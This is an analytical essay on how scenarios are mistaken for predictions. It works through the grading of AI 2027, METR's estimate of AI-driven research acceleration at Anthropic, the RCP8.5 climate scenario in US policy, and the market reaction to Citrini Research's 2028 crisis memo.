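### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues asked people to check *AI 2027* against events, and two of them did so in February 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) looked at events up to the end of 2025. They concluded that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

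For each measurable prediction in *AI 2027*, a "pace of progress" multiplier compares the speed of real events with the speed of the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means they match, and 0.5 means real events take two months to cover what the scenario covers in one. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. The scenario has a leading company at $500 billion by June, two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation around October, after six months, so its multiplier is about 2 ÷ 6, or a third.

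| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

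To get one number from many, Lifland and Kokotajlo first combined the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions directly would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The results differ because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Suppose those seven run at full pace, and eight others, two in each of four categories, run at half pace. Then

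by prediction: (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.73

by category: (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.60

They preferred categories because they were never very unsure how much computing power companies would buy, only what AI could do with it. That seems right, and it also made their forecast look worse. But no average is neutral here, and the 65% figure depends partly on how much weight they chose to give computing power.

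For one measure, it wasn't clear what the prediction had been. METR's 80% time horizon for coding tasks was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve that Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared. Growth was therefore slightly faster than predicted or much slower, depending on which curve is treated as the prediction.

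### The worst score

The story in *AI 2027* depends most on AI speeding up AI research, and that measure did worst. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this "uplift" was at only 17% of the predicted pace in the February grading. In its view, the 65% came mainly from things like benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction, and customers do pay for real uses.

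Part of the low score comes from a revised starting point. After *AI 2027* came out, a METR trial found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them. Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. They thought that by the end of the year it was helping about as much as they had originally estimated for the start. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project said this arguably made the score too harsh.

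Suppose a scenario has AI's speed-up rising from 10% to 30%, while the true figure rises from zero to 12% over the same period. The true speed-up grew by 12 percentage points against a predicted 20, a pace of 60%. Measured from the scenario's starting value of 10%, however, it gained only 2 points, a pace of 10%. Both figures are fair descriptions. The 10% figure shows how far the world is behind the scenario, while the 60% figure is a better guide to how fast that gap is growing.

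A note added by July 2026 raised the overall pace to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which metrics they included and how they averaged them. Progress had probably sped up, but they had also dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the August figure is not strictly comparable with February's. They also counted some clear misses. China had not merged its AI companies' work into one national effort, which happens in the story in mid-2026, and answers to a survey question about how much the public cares about AI had hardly changed.

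### Behind the story, ahead of the forecasters

A pace below 100% doesn't mean that progress was slower than the authors expected, because their medians were later than the story's dates. In the story the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. Taking the middle of each median year, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2030 for Lifland, and assuming a steady pace, their forecasts correspond to

Kokotajlo: 23 ÷ 39 ≈ 59%

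Lifland: 23 ÷ 63 ≈ 37%

At 65%, the world was behind *AI 2027*, a little ahead of Kokotajlo's median and far ahead of Lifland's. Assuming a steady pace is crude, because everyone involved expected progress to speed up near the end.

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same kind of arithmetic to adjust the scenario's dates. In *AI 2027*, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, or months 21 to 33 after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives months 32 to 51, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved the range later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected companies' computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

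Most of the people grading *AI 2027* also wrote it. They decided which sentences counted as predictions and how to group them. They published the full spreadsheet and put the lower average in the headline, so it is hard to accuse them of inflating their score, but a generous grader could easily count a vague sentence such as "the agents are impressive in theory but in practice unreliable" as correct. Some of the correct predictions were also easy to make. They admit that their description of how companies train a model to follow a written set of principles was already true when they published it.

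Outsiders have disagreed about whether AI 2027 is on schedule. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a reader's review from the autumn of 2025, found events only about one month behind, since nearly everything due by August had happened by the end of September. Five months of predicted events had therefore taken six months, a pace of 83%, and at that pace the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 would take 40. The review also noted that these had been the easiest predictions to verify. The climate comparisons did not come from outsiders, since Pielke was updating his own paper and Hausfather and Peters were defending theirs.

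### The November 2026 update

The measure that scored worst in February scored best by November. METR had spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, from August to October, investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

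Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

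METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively put AI's share at about 80%, with other factors more important in late 2025. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) is consistent with other factors contributing. It tested several curves by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to, and by April three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch traced this to reasoning models, a new kind of model, which companies can invent without AI doing the research.

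Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out what it meant for *AI 2027*. They put the acceleration due to AI at 1.7 times the historical pace. METR's numbers lead to about that figure whether one splits the acceleration by adding or by multiplying:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

In the scenario, AI doesn't speed up progress by that much until about April 2027, so on this measure the world was five months ahead of the story.

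Lifland and colleagues stress that making all of AI progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power, and AI doesn't increase the supply of it. If progress depended equally on labour and computing power, for instance, in proportion to the square root of each, labour would have to become 1.7² ≈ 2.9 times as productive to achieve that speedup with the same computing power.

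The result surprised them because in August even the most aggressive version of their model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Previously, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance of it before 2029. They also now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

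They reached the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
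| Their own model, keeping only runs that match an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement among the five rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods start from METR's estimate or from data about the same company. If METR's estimate is too high, the methods that use it will all give dates that are too early.

The last row uses the method that Pielke used on emissions scenarios. The team took a large collection of simulated futures, kept those that agreed with recent data and recorded where they led. The same weakness is more serious here, because the runs had to match only one number for one month. When the team also required them to match a second observation, an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because the remaining runs were speeding up less steeply. Further data will be available soon, though, since this forecast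 covers only the following year, whereas projections from an emissions filter applied in 2026 extend to 2100.

Other readers of METR's report reached similar conclusions. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report and saw only the public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she interprets the report as showing that Anthropic had already met its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. The policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

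### How both can be true

By July, fifteen months after publication, the average metric had advanced at 75% of the scenario's pace, which put it nearly four months behind (0.25 × 15). In November, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. These results are compatible because the July figure measures how far AI has progressed since April 2025, while the November figure measures how fast it is progressing now.

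The November result is also narrower than the July average, covering one company and one cause of progress rather than benchmark scores, company finances and data centres across the industry. If METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is the better guide, and AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, then AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 ≈ 1.3. That would remove most of the support for the claim to be five months ahead. *AI 2027* follows a single leading company, so comparing it with one company is fair if Anthropic's own numbers are reliable.

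The jump from last place to first is also partly due to a change in how the graders measured AI's usefulness to researchers. In February they had a few productivity studies and a lot of anecdotes. By November they had an estimate based on the trend in model scores at Anthropic. AI surely became much more useful to researchers in between, but nobody measured it the same way at both dates, so it is unclear exactly how much of the jump was real.

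For a forecast about 2027, the speed is more informative than the average. OpenAI's valuation could lag the scenario for years without affecting when AI takes over AI research, but the whole scenario depends on an acceleration that feeds on itself. Unfortunately, few people can check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. METR took no payment from Anthropic and, unlike the AI Futures Project, had no scenario of its own to defend, but other researchers have to trust its interpretation of the redacted evidence.

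In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be very confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. Nine months later, they thought it probably would. The new forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Lifland and colleagues call for such a slowdown in the same post. If companies or governments agree to one and 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast will not have been wrong.

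## Scenarios in government decisions and financial markets

Officials and investors usually have to act long before anyone can check a scenario against events. They often act on a summary, a headline or someone else's account of the scenario, any of which can leave out the scenario's assumptions.

### Planning for a future nobody expects

A planner can base a decision on a high-emission scenario without thinking it likely. In the example of the coastal town, the high scenario has a 5% chance, and under it there is a 90% chance of a flood that would do $2 billion of damage. Suppose the town can build an ordinary sea wall or, for another $50 million, a taller one that would hold back even that flood. If p is the probability of the high scenario, the extra height saves on average

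0.90 × $2 billion × p = $1.8 billion × p

At 5% this comes to $90 million, so the taller wall is worth building, although the town will probably never need it. The planner only has to judge whether p is above $50 million ÷ $1.8 billion ≈ 2.8%.

If she took the high scenario as certain, the same formula would justify spending up to $1.8 billion on the extra height, twenty times as much as at 5%. But if the extra height costs $50 million, she would build the same wall either way. Readers therefore can't tell from plans marked "designed for RCP8.5" how likely the planner thought RCP8.5 was, and an insurer or reporter may later conclude that the town expects it.

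National assessments can leave the same gap. The US National Climate Assessment of 2018 relied mainly on two pathways and called RCP8.5 the "higher" scenario and RCP4.5 the "lower" one. These labels are accurate and don't indicate how likely either pathway is. But a reader who wants to know what will happen without strong climate policy will probably pick the higher of the two.

### The order on "gold standard science"

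Opponents of climate regulation wanted the government to stop using RCP8.5 altogether. In 2023 the Heritage Foundation, a right-wing think tank, published Project 2025, a list of policies for a second Trump term. McSweeney and colleagues quote its "day-one" demand that the Environmental Protection Agency stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios, including those based on RCP8.5".

That demand covers both good and bad uses of the scenario. The agency would exaggerate the benefits of a new rule if it treated the damage under RCP8.5 as the expected damage. But without a high scenario, it might miss the risk of flooding at a toxic waste site near the coast.

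In May 2025 the complaint became part of an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Trump, 2025), which gave RCP8.5 as one example of science that the previous government had used or publicised in a "highly misleading manner". The order said that agencies had used RCP8.5 to study what climate change might do if warming were "higher". It described RCP8.5 as a worst case based on highly unlikely assumptions, such as coal use greater than the recoverable reserves, and said scientists had warned that "presenting RCP 8.5 as a likely outcome is misleading".

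Hausfather and Peters had given this warning in *Nature* five years earlier. But Trump doesn't accuse any agency of presenting RCP8.5 as likely in the three sentences. He says only that agencies worked out what would happen in a higher-warming scenario, which is what RCP8.5 was made for. Readers have to infer that officials presented that scenario as the likely one. Some officials may have done so, but Trump would have needed to quote one of their reports to show it.

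The order's description of RCP8.5 is also imprecise. About a tenth of the published no-policy scenarios had higher forcing, so RCP8.5 was never the worst case in the literature. The order also refers to "end-of-century coal use", which sounds like the coal burned in one year around 2100, but the critics' argument is about the total burned over the century. Pielke (2025), in *What is a “Worst Case” Climate Scenario?*, wrote that the administration's account fell short of the "gold standard" and perhaps even of a "bronze standard". He was not defending RCP8.5, which he called "implausibly extreme" in the same article.

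The White House's fact sheet about the order, *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025), was worded even more loosely than the order. The table compares the two.

| | Executive order | Fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| What agencies did with RCP8.5 | Assessed potential effects in a "higher" warming scenario | Justified policies that hamper the American energy industry |
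| What scientists called misleading | Presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome | RCP8.5 itself, or its assumptions about coal |

Scientists had criticised how RCP8.5 was described, but the White House fact sheet presented this as criticism of the scenario itself. Like people who called RCP8.5 "business as usual", the White House left out the scenario's assumptions, but it treated the scenario as a bad forecast. A year later, Trump called its projections "wrong".

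### The vice president and AI 2027

*AI 2027* reached the White House within weeks, apparently through ordinary reading. On 15 May 2025 the *New York Times* published columnist Ross Douthat's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), which also ran under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had been 2028 since February, so the headline suggested more confidence in 2027 than he had.

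Later that month Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance at the American embassy in Rome. After listing some worries about AI, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He added that he hadn't listened to the podcast. Vance didn't name the paper or its author, but the blogger Zvi, who quotes the exchange in *AI #117*, takes the paper to be *AI 2027*. Given the timing, that is very likely right.

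Vance does not seem to have accepted the timetable of *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research within a year. He expected "a relatively slow pace of change", and someone who treated the story as a forecast would not call the pace slow. He thought AI would mostly make workers more productive, and compared it to the cash machine, which was supposed to put bank tellers out of work but, he said, left the country with more of them than before. Zvi thought the comparison was wrong because a general AI could also do the jobs that displaced workers would move to.

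Vance took the dangers more seriously. He feared that bank accounts might stop being secure, that AI might disrupt communications through space, and that teenagers might prefer chatbots to people. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "I don't know," Vance answered, because China might not pause. The committee in *AI 2027* faces the same choice. But Vance could have come across the dilemma in many other places, since people had argued about an AI race with China for years.

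On this evidence he read the story as a possibility worth worrying about, which is reasonable, but his answers do not show that it changed any policy. Zvi also quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who pointed out that senior politicians and their staff will get their information from somewhere, and asked whether critics of such essays would prefer a television pundit. This is a good argument for writing clearly about AI for people in power, but a weaker one for putting a year in the title, because a busy official may remember little besides the year.

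### A memo from June 2028

Investors reacted much more visibly to another AI scenario. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) on the newsletter platform Substack on Sunday 22 February 2026. The firm wrote the essay with the investor Alap Shah, who had the idea for it. The preface reads, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction."

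After the preface, the essay takes the form of a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, American unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak of nearly 8,000 in October 2026. The crisis in this scenario happens because AI works so well.

In Citrini's scenario, the trouble starts when coding agents let companies build their own versions of software they used to rent, which forces software firms to lower their prices and lay off staff. Shopping agents then compare every delivery app and avoid card fees, which wipes out DoorDash's margins and badly hurts American Express. Professionals who lose their jobs spend less. Software companies default on their loans, including a $5 billion loan to the customer service firm Zendesk, and by June 2028 lenders have begun to doubt even the safest borrowers in the $13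 trillion mortgage market. Citrini tells much of this through invented headlines that carry dates and the names of real news agencies.

The scenario depends on a loop in which companies replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies whose sales fall protect their profits by buying more AI and laying off more workers. To explain why AI budgets would grow even as sales fall, Citrini gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI and now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its total costs have fallen by 14% while its AI budget has quadrupled.

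Citrini calls this a loop with "no natural brake", which is a stronger assumption than it may sound. Suppose every job lost leads to r further job losses in the next round. Then

total losses = first round × (1 + r + r² + …) = first round ÷ (1 − r), if r is less than 1

If the first round eliminates a million jobs, the total is 2 million when r is 0.5 and 10 million when r is 0.9. The total grows without limit only if r stays at 1 or above. A reader can therefore accept every step of the story, including that layoffs cause more layoffs, and still expect the damage to stop well short of a crisis.

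### The next day on Wall Street

On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones 1.7%. CNN, as quoted in Observational Epidemiology's *More takes on Citrini* (2026), reported that shares mentioned in the essay "tumbled", and American Express had its worst day since April. Some of the day's largest falls were at companies that the essay never mentions, although many people thought the essay was clearly to blame.

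| Company | Fall on 23 February | Named in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13% | No |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | No |
| AppLovin | 9.1% | No |
| KKR | 8.9% | Yes |
| American Express | 7.2% | Yes |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Yes |
| Blue Owl Capital | 3.4% | Yes |

Journalists picked most of these companies because their shares had fallen a lot, so the table doesn't rule out that being named in the essay had an effect. It does show that a large fall that day is poor evidence of the essay's influence. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) said that many stocks named in the essay had tanked, then listed Datadog, CrowdStrike, Zscaler and IBM, none of which the essay mentions.

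Investors also had plenty of other news to consider. Over the weekend President Trump had announced temporary tariffs of 15% on other countries, up from the 10% he had announced on Friday after the Supreme Court struck down his earlier ones. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, an Associated Press report on the day's trading, covers the tariffs, a snowstorm that hit airline shares and a disappointing drug trial, but does not mention Citrini. It connects the fall in CrowdStrike to a new Anthropic tool that looks for security flaws in software. Horner (2026), in *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns*, attributes the pressure on IBM and Microsoft to Anthropic's announcement that its coding tool, Claude Code, could do more, and adds that Citrini's essay then made fears worse.

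Investors had sold shares over the same worries before the essay was published. On 12 February the S&P 500 fell 1.6%, more than it fell the day after publication, as investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reports that AppLovin lost almost a fifth of its value that day.

The timing on the 23rd also slightly weakens the case that the essay caused the fall. The essay had circulated widely over the weekend, yet the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and rose briefly before falling, according to Sosnick's *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (2026). Perhaps traders needed the morning to read the 7,000-word essay or to notice that others had read it. Sosnick wrote that the immediate cause "is said to be" the Citrini report, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that a work of fiction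 may have "partly caused" the dip.

### An event study of the same three days

Economists try to separate one piece of news from another with an event study, which compares how a share moved with how it would normally have moved given the rest of the market. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × benchmark return)

The researcher estimates α and β for each company from earlier trading, in this case about 100 days of it.

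*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applies this method to 31 companies around 24 February. It studies Anthropic's announcements about COBOL, an old programming language that banks and insurers still depend on. AI that can modernise old code threatens firms that earn money from maintaining it, and the study finds the largest losses among those firms.

| Group | 23 to 25 February | 24 and 25 February only |
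|---|---|---|
| 8 firms that sell services for old software | −6.4% | −0.9% |
| 16 banks, insurers and payment firms | −2.6% | +0.3% |

Subtracting the second column from the first gives the abnormal return on Monday the 23rd, about −5.5% for the software service firms and −2.9% for the financial firms. Nearly all the effect therefore came on the day when the Anthropic news, the tariffs and the reaction to Citrini's essay overlapped. A method that uses daily prices can't separate their effects.

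The choice of companies makes this even harder. The 16 financial firms include American Express and Capital One, which both do badly in Citrini's story, so some of the loss the study links to COBOL may be due to the essay. The benchmark averages seven technology companies, including ServiceNow, whose shares fall 18% in one of Citrini's invented headlines. If the essay pushed the benchmark down, the other companies' abnormal returns look better than they should. The study is presented as exploratory, and its finding that investors distinguish between kinds of companies is plausible, but it can't be used to show whether the essay moved the market.

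A study of the essay's own effect would compare the share prices of companies the essay names with those of close competitors it leaves out, preferably minute by minute. That comparison could still overstate the effect, because Citrini presumably named companies that already looked vulnerable to AI, and their shares would tend to fall further on any day of bad news about AI.

### Citadel's reply

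Two days after the essay appeared, Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). He opened by noting that unemployment was 4.28%, that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year before, and that surveys showed little change in how many people used AI at work every day.

These figures are weak evidence against a story about 2028. In the essay, profits and share prices boom until October 2026, and Citrini states at the end that the harmful loops "have not begun". Both Citrini and its critics would expect low unemployment in February 2026. The job postings count slightly against the essay, which places the first AI layoffs in early 2026.

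In the better arguments, Flight accepts that AI may improve very quickly but disputes what would follow. One is that if companies everywhere replaced office workers with AI, they would need far more chips and electricity, which would raise the price of running AI. Once AI costs more than a person for some task, companies stop replacing people at that task. This is the kind of natural brake that Citrini says is missing. Its strength depends on whether chipmakers and power companies can expand faster than demand, and in Citrini's essay AI keeps getting cheaper.

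Flight argues that output can't keep rising while total demand collapses, because output has to equal the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. This is a fair objection to what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary people. It is a weaker objection to the recession in the essay, because output is also falling by then.

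Suppose AI moves $100 billion a year from wages to profits. If workers would have spent $90 billion of it and shareholders spend $50 billion, consumption falls by $40 billion. Companies, the government or foreign buyers have to spend another $40 billion to make up the difference. Flight expects them to, because companies invest their profits and democratic governments usually respond to mass unemployment. Some of this spending already appears in Citrini's essay, where technology companies are still spending $150 to $200 billion a quarter on data centres during the crisis. Citrini would presumably reply that Congress is slow, since the government in its story is still arguing about a rescue in June 2028.

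Flight ends by listing what a lasting collapse in demand would require: much faster adoption of AI, almost complete replacement of workers, no government response, very little new investment and no limit on computing power. This is the most useful part of his reply, because it turns a story into conditions that readers can judge separately. The list may be too strict, however, because a milder version of Citrini's scenario, with stagnant wages and a long but shallow slump, would not need all five conditions.

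Something roughly like that milder version has happened before. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this period the "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that Allen thinks Britain and the United States have been in another such pause since the early 1970s. Workers can evidently miss out on the gains from new technology for decades. But Britain's economy was growing at the time, so the precedent supports Citrini's worries about wages much better than its story of a crash.

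### Who took the scenario for a prediction?

It is tempting to conclude that investors ignored the disclaimer. Share prices can't show that, because a price reflects many possible futures at once. Suppose investors think the S&P 500 is worth 4,960 in Citrini's scenario (38% below 8,000) and 7,000 otherwise. If p is the chance they give the scenario, a fair price is

7,000 − 2,040 × p

The index closed at about 6,910 on the Friday before the essay and 6,838 on the Monday after it. With these invented valuations, p rose from about 4% to 8%. So even if the essay had caused the entire fall, investors would still have thought the scenario very unlikely. Investors can raise their estimate that much after reading a good argument and still understand that it describes a scenario.

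American Express is harder to explain this way. If its shares would be worth half as much in the scenario, a 7.2% fall means that p rose by about 14 percentage points, which is a lot for an essay with no new data about the company. But a trader can sell without believing the essay, because she expects others to sell. Heath Terry of the bank Citi made a similar point in ThinkAdvisor's article (2026), which has the same title as Bloomberg's. He thought few investors had strong convictions about AI, so a doomsday scenario was "enough to shake some people out of their positions". In *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street*, Rennison (2026) also took the reaction as a sign of how nervous the market already was.

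Nobody published the essay without its disclaimer, so nobody knows whether prices would have fallen further without it. The disclaimer may have worked quite well. It reached at least some traders through Newsquawk, a news service for traders, which noted in its summary of the day that this was "not the firm's base-case scenario".

The essay's critics took less notice of its disclaimer. Flight mocked the idea that anyone could infer the future of jobs "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario, though Citrini had claimed no such certainty. Lichtenberg called the essay fiction in his first sentence, but soon wrote that Citrini "predicts a bloodbath in private credit". He also wrote that the essay "insists" that software and consulting jobs are "currently collapsing", but in the essay those job postings fall in November and December 2026, nine months after he wrote. A reader who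 knew the essay only through these replies would think that Citrini had made a confident forecast and misdescribed the current job market.

According to Daly's *The Convergence Problem*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds*, the 1938 radio play that presented a Martian invasion through fake news bulletins. The comparison suits the invented headlines. But unlike a Martian invasion in 1938, AI was already a worry for many investors, who did not need to mistake fiction for fact in order to sell.

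Citrini also weakened the disclaimer. Shah told reporters that he wanted the scenario to "galvanize folks a little bit", and the essay's last lines leave the 2028 setting to address readers in February 2026. Citrini says it is certain that some of the scenario won't happen, but equally certain that machine intelligence will keep accelerating. It adds that the premium on human intelligence "will narrow", and invites investors to ask how much of their portfolios depends on "assumptions that won't survive the decade". These are unconditional forecasts. The disclaimer applied only to the story, so an investor who sold software shares because of these forecasts had not overlooked it.

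## How revised scenarios are reported as failed predictions

A reader who mistakes a scenario for a prediction will see a revised scenario as an admission that the prediction failed. The coastal town's advisers gave the high-emission scenario a 5% chance, which put the overall risk of a flood at 23.5%. Suppose they later decide that such high emissions are no longer worth considering and set the scenario's probability, p, to zero. The formula 0.2 + 0.7p then gives a risk of 20%, which is 3.5 percentage points lower than their earlier estimate. But a resident who read "90% chance of flood" in the newspaper sees the figure drop from 90% to 20% and will think the experts were badly wrong.

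In 2026, revisions to climate scenarios and to *AI 2027* were both reported as failed predictions. RCP8.5's developers had never predicted that it would happen, so they had no prediction to withdraw. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had made forecasts and did change them, but several newspapers misreported the old forecast, the new one or who held it.

### The seven new scenarios

In April 2026 ScenarioMIP published the design of its new set of scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions. The new set has seven scenarios, replacing the previous round's eight.

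| Scenario | What the designers asked for |
|---|---|
| High | Emissions as high as plausible, with governments rolling back climate policy |
| High-to-Low | Close to High until the second half of the century, then a rapid fall to net zero carbon dioxide in 2100 |
| Medium | Current policies, frozen as of 2025 |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then a gradual fall to net zero carbon dioxide in 2100 |
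| Low | Warming likely to stay below 2°C, with no return to 1.5°C this century |
| Very Low | Warming of 1.5°C at the end of the century, after exceeding it by as little as plausible |
| Low-to-Negative | The same end point as Very Low, after exceeding 1.5°C by more |

Net zero means people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit. In the High scenario's storyline, policy is rolled back and the rapid growth of renewable energy slows substantially.

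McSweeney and colleagues put warming under the High scenario at about 3.3°C in 2100, with a range of 2.5°C to 4.4°C. For SSP5-8.5, the IPCC's sixth assessment gave 4.4°C for the last two decades of the century, with a range of 3.3°C to 5.7°C. The top of the new range is the same as the old central estimate. Dropping SSP5-8.5 removes an emissions path, but 4.4°C of warming remains possible even with the lower emissions in High, if the climate responds strongly.

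The next results may show an even wider range, because ScenarioMIP now calls for most climate models to start from carbon dioxide emissions instead of concentrations set in advance.

The designers also cut the low end of the range. Many of the old low pathways had emissions falling in the early 2020s, which did not happen. Chris Smith, one of the designers, told McSweeney and colleagues that even the lowest new scenario peaks at about 1.7°C, and that the world can no longer hold warming to 1.5°C in the short or medium term. He called the result a mix of good and bad news. If dropping SSP5-8.5 were an admission that scientists had been too gloomy, dropping the lowest pathways would be an admission that they had been too hopeful.

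### Trump's post and the IPCC's reply

On 16 May 2026, less than six weeks after the paper came out, Donald Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE!" on Truth Social. He claimed that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee just admitted that its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG!" and that Democrats had used climate activism to scare Americans and pay for "bogus research programs".

Almost nothing in Trump's claim is right. The IPCC, the committee he presumably meant, did not make RCP8.5 and had not published anything that called a scenario wrong. ScenarioMIP had published a statement that such emissions had *become* implausible, which is a judgment about 2026. The IPCC had already reported in 2021 that the likelihood of these scenarios was considered low, so there was little new for it to admit. Trump's executive order of May 2025 had more accurately described RCP8.5 as a worst-case scenario.

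McSweeney and colleagues collected the press coverage. The *New York Post* wrote that the IPCC "had quietly adjusted" its scenarios. The Daily Caller, a pro-Trump news site, reported that IPCC researchers had replaced the extreme pathway with seven alternatives. *The Australian* wrote that scientists had "quietly scrapped the apocalyptic forecasts" that had terrified the public. Fox News also covered the post. Much of the reporting came from outlets owned by Rupert Murdoch's companies.

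"Quietly" is a poor description of what ScenarioMIP did. It presented its first ideas in two webinars in September 2023, sent a draft to about 80 people later that year and held an open review in May 2024. The journal opened the manuscript to public discussion on 30 January 2025, more than 15 months before Trump's post. "Forecasts" is more misleading, because scrapping a forecast suggests that it was wrong, while scientists may replace a scenario only because they have newer data.

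In its statement of 20 May, the IPCC said that the scenarios were not its own and attributed the paper to research coordinated by the World Climate Research Programme. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's working group on climate science, added that the new set would be one of many that the panel assesses. These comments clarify who made the scenarios, but they do little to correct the belief that somebody, at the IPCC or elsewhere, predicted the world of RCP8.5 and has now withdrawn the prediction.

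That reader may have had good reason to believe it, because researchers and journalists had told the public for years that RCP8.5 was "business as usual". Anyone who took this to mean "where we are heading" had been given a prediction. Trump misdescribed what scientists had done in 2026, but some of them had helped make his account believable.

McSweeney and colleagues object that scenarios are not predictions, so calling RCP8.5 "wrong" misrepresents its purpose. They are right that its emissions were not a forecast. But researchers who publish a scenario do claim that its assumptions are consistent with each other and could come true, and that claim can be wrong. There is a real disagreement about whether it was wrong for RCP8.5, though louder arguments about the IPCC obscure it.

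### Was RCP8.5 ever plausible?

Smith thinks that RCP8.5 was a plausible future in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future" by slowing the growth of emissions. Hausfather, Peters and Forster also think it became implausible as clean energy got cheaper and governments acted. Pielke and Ritchie think the scenario was never plausible, because it assumed more coal use than was ever achievable.

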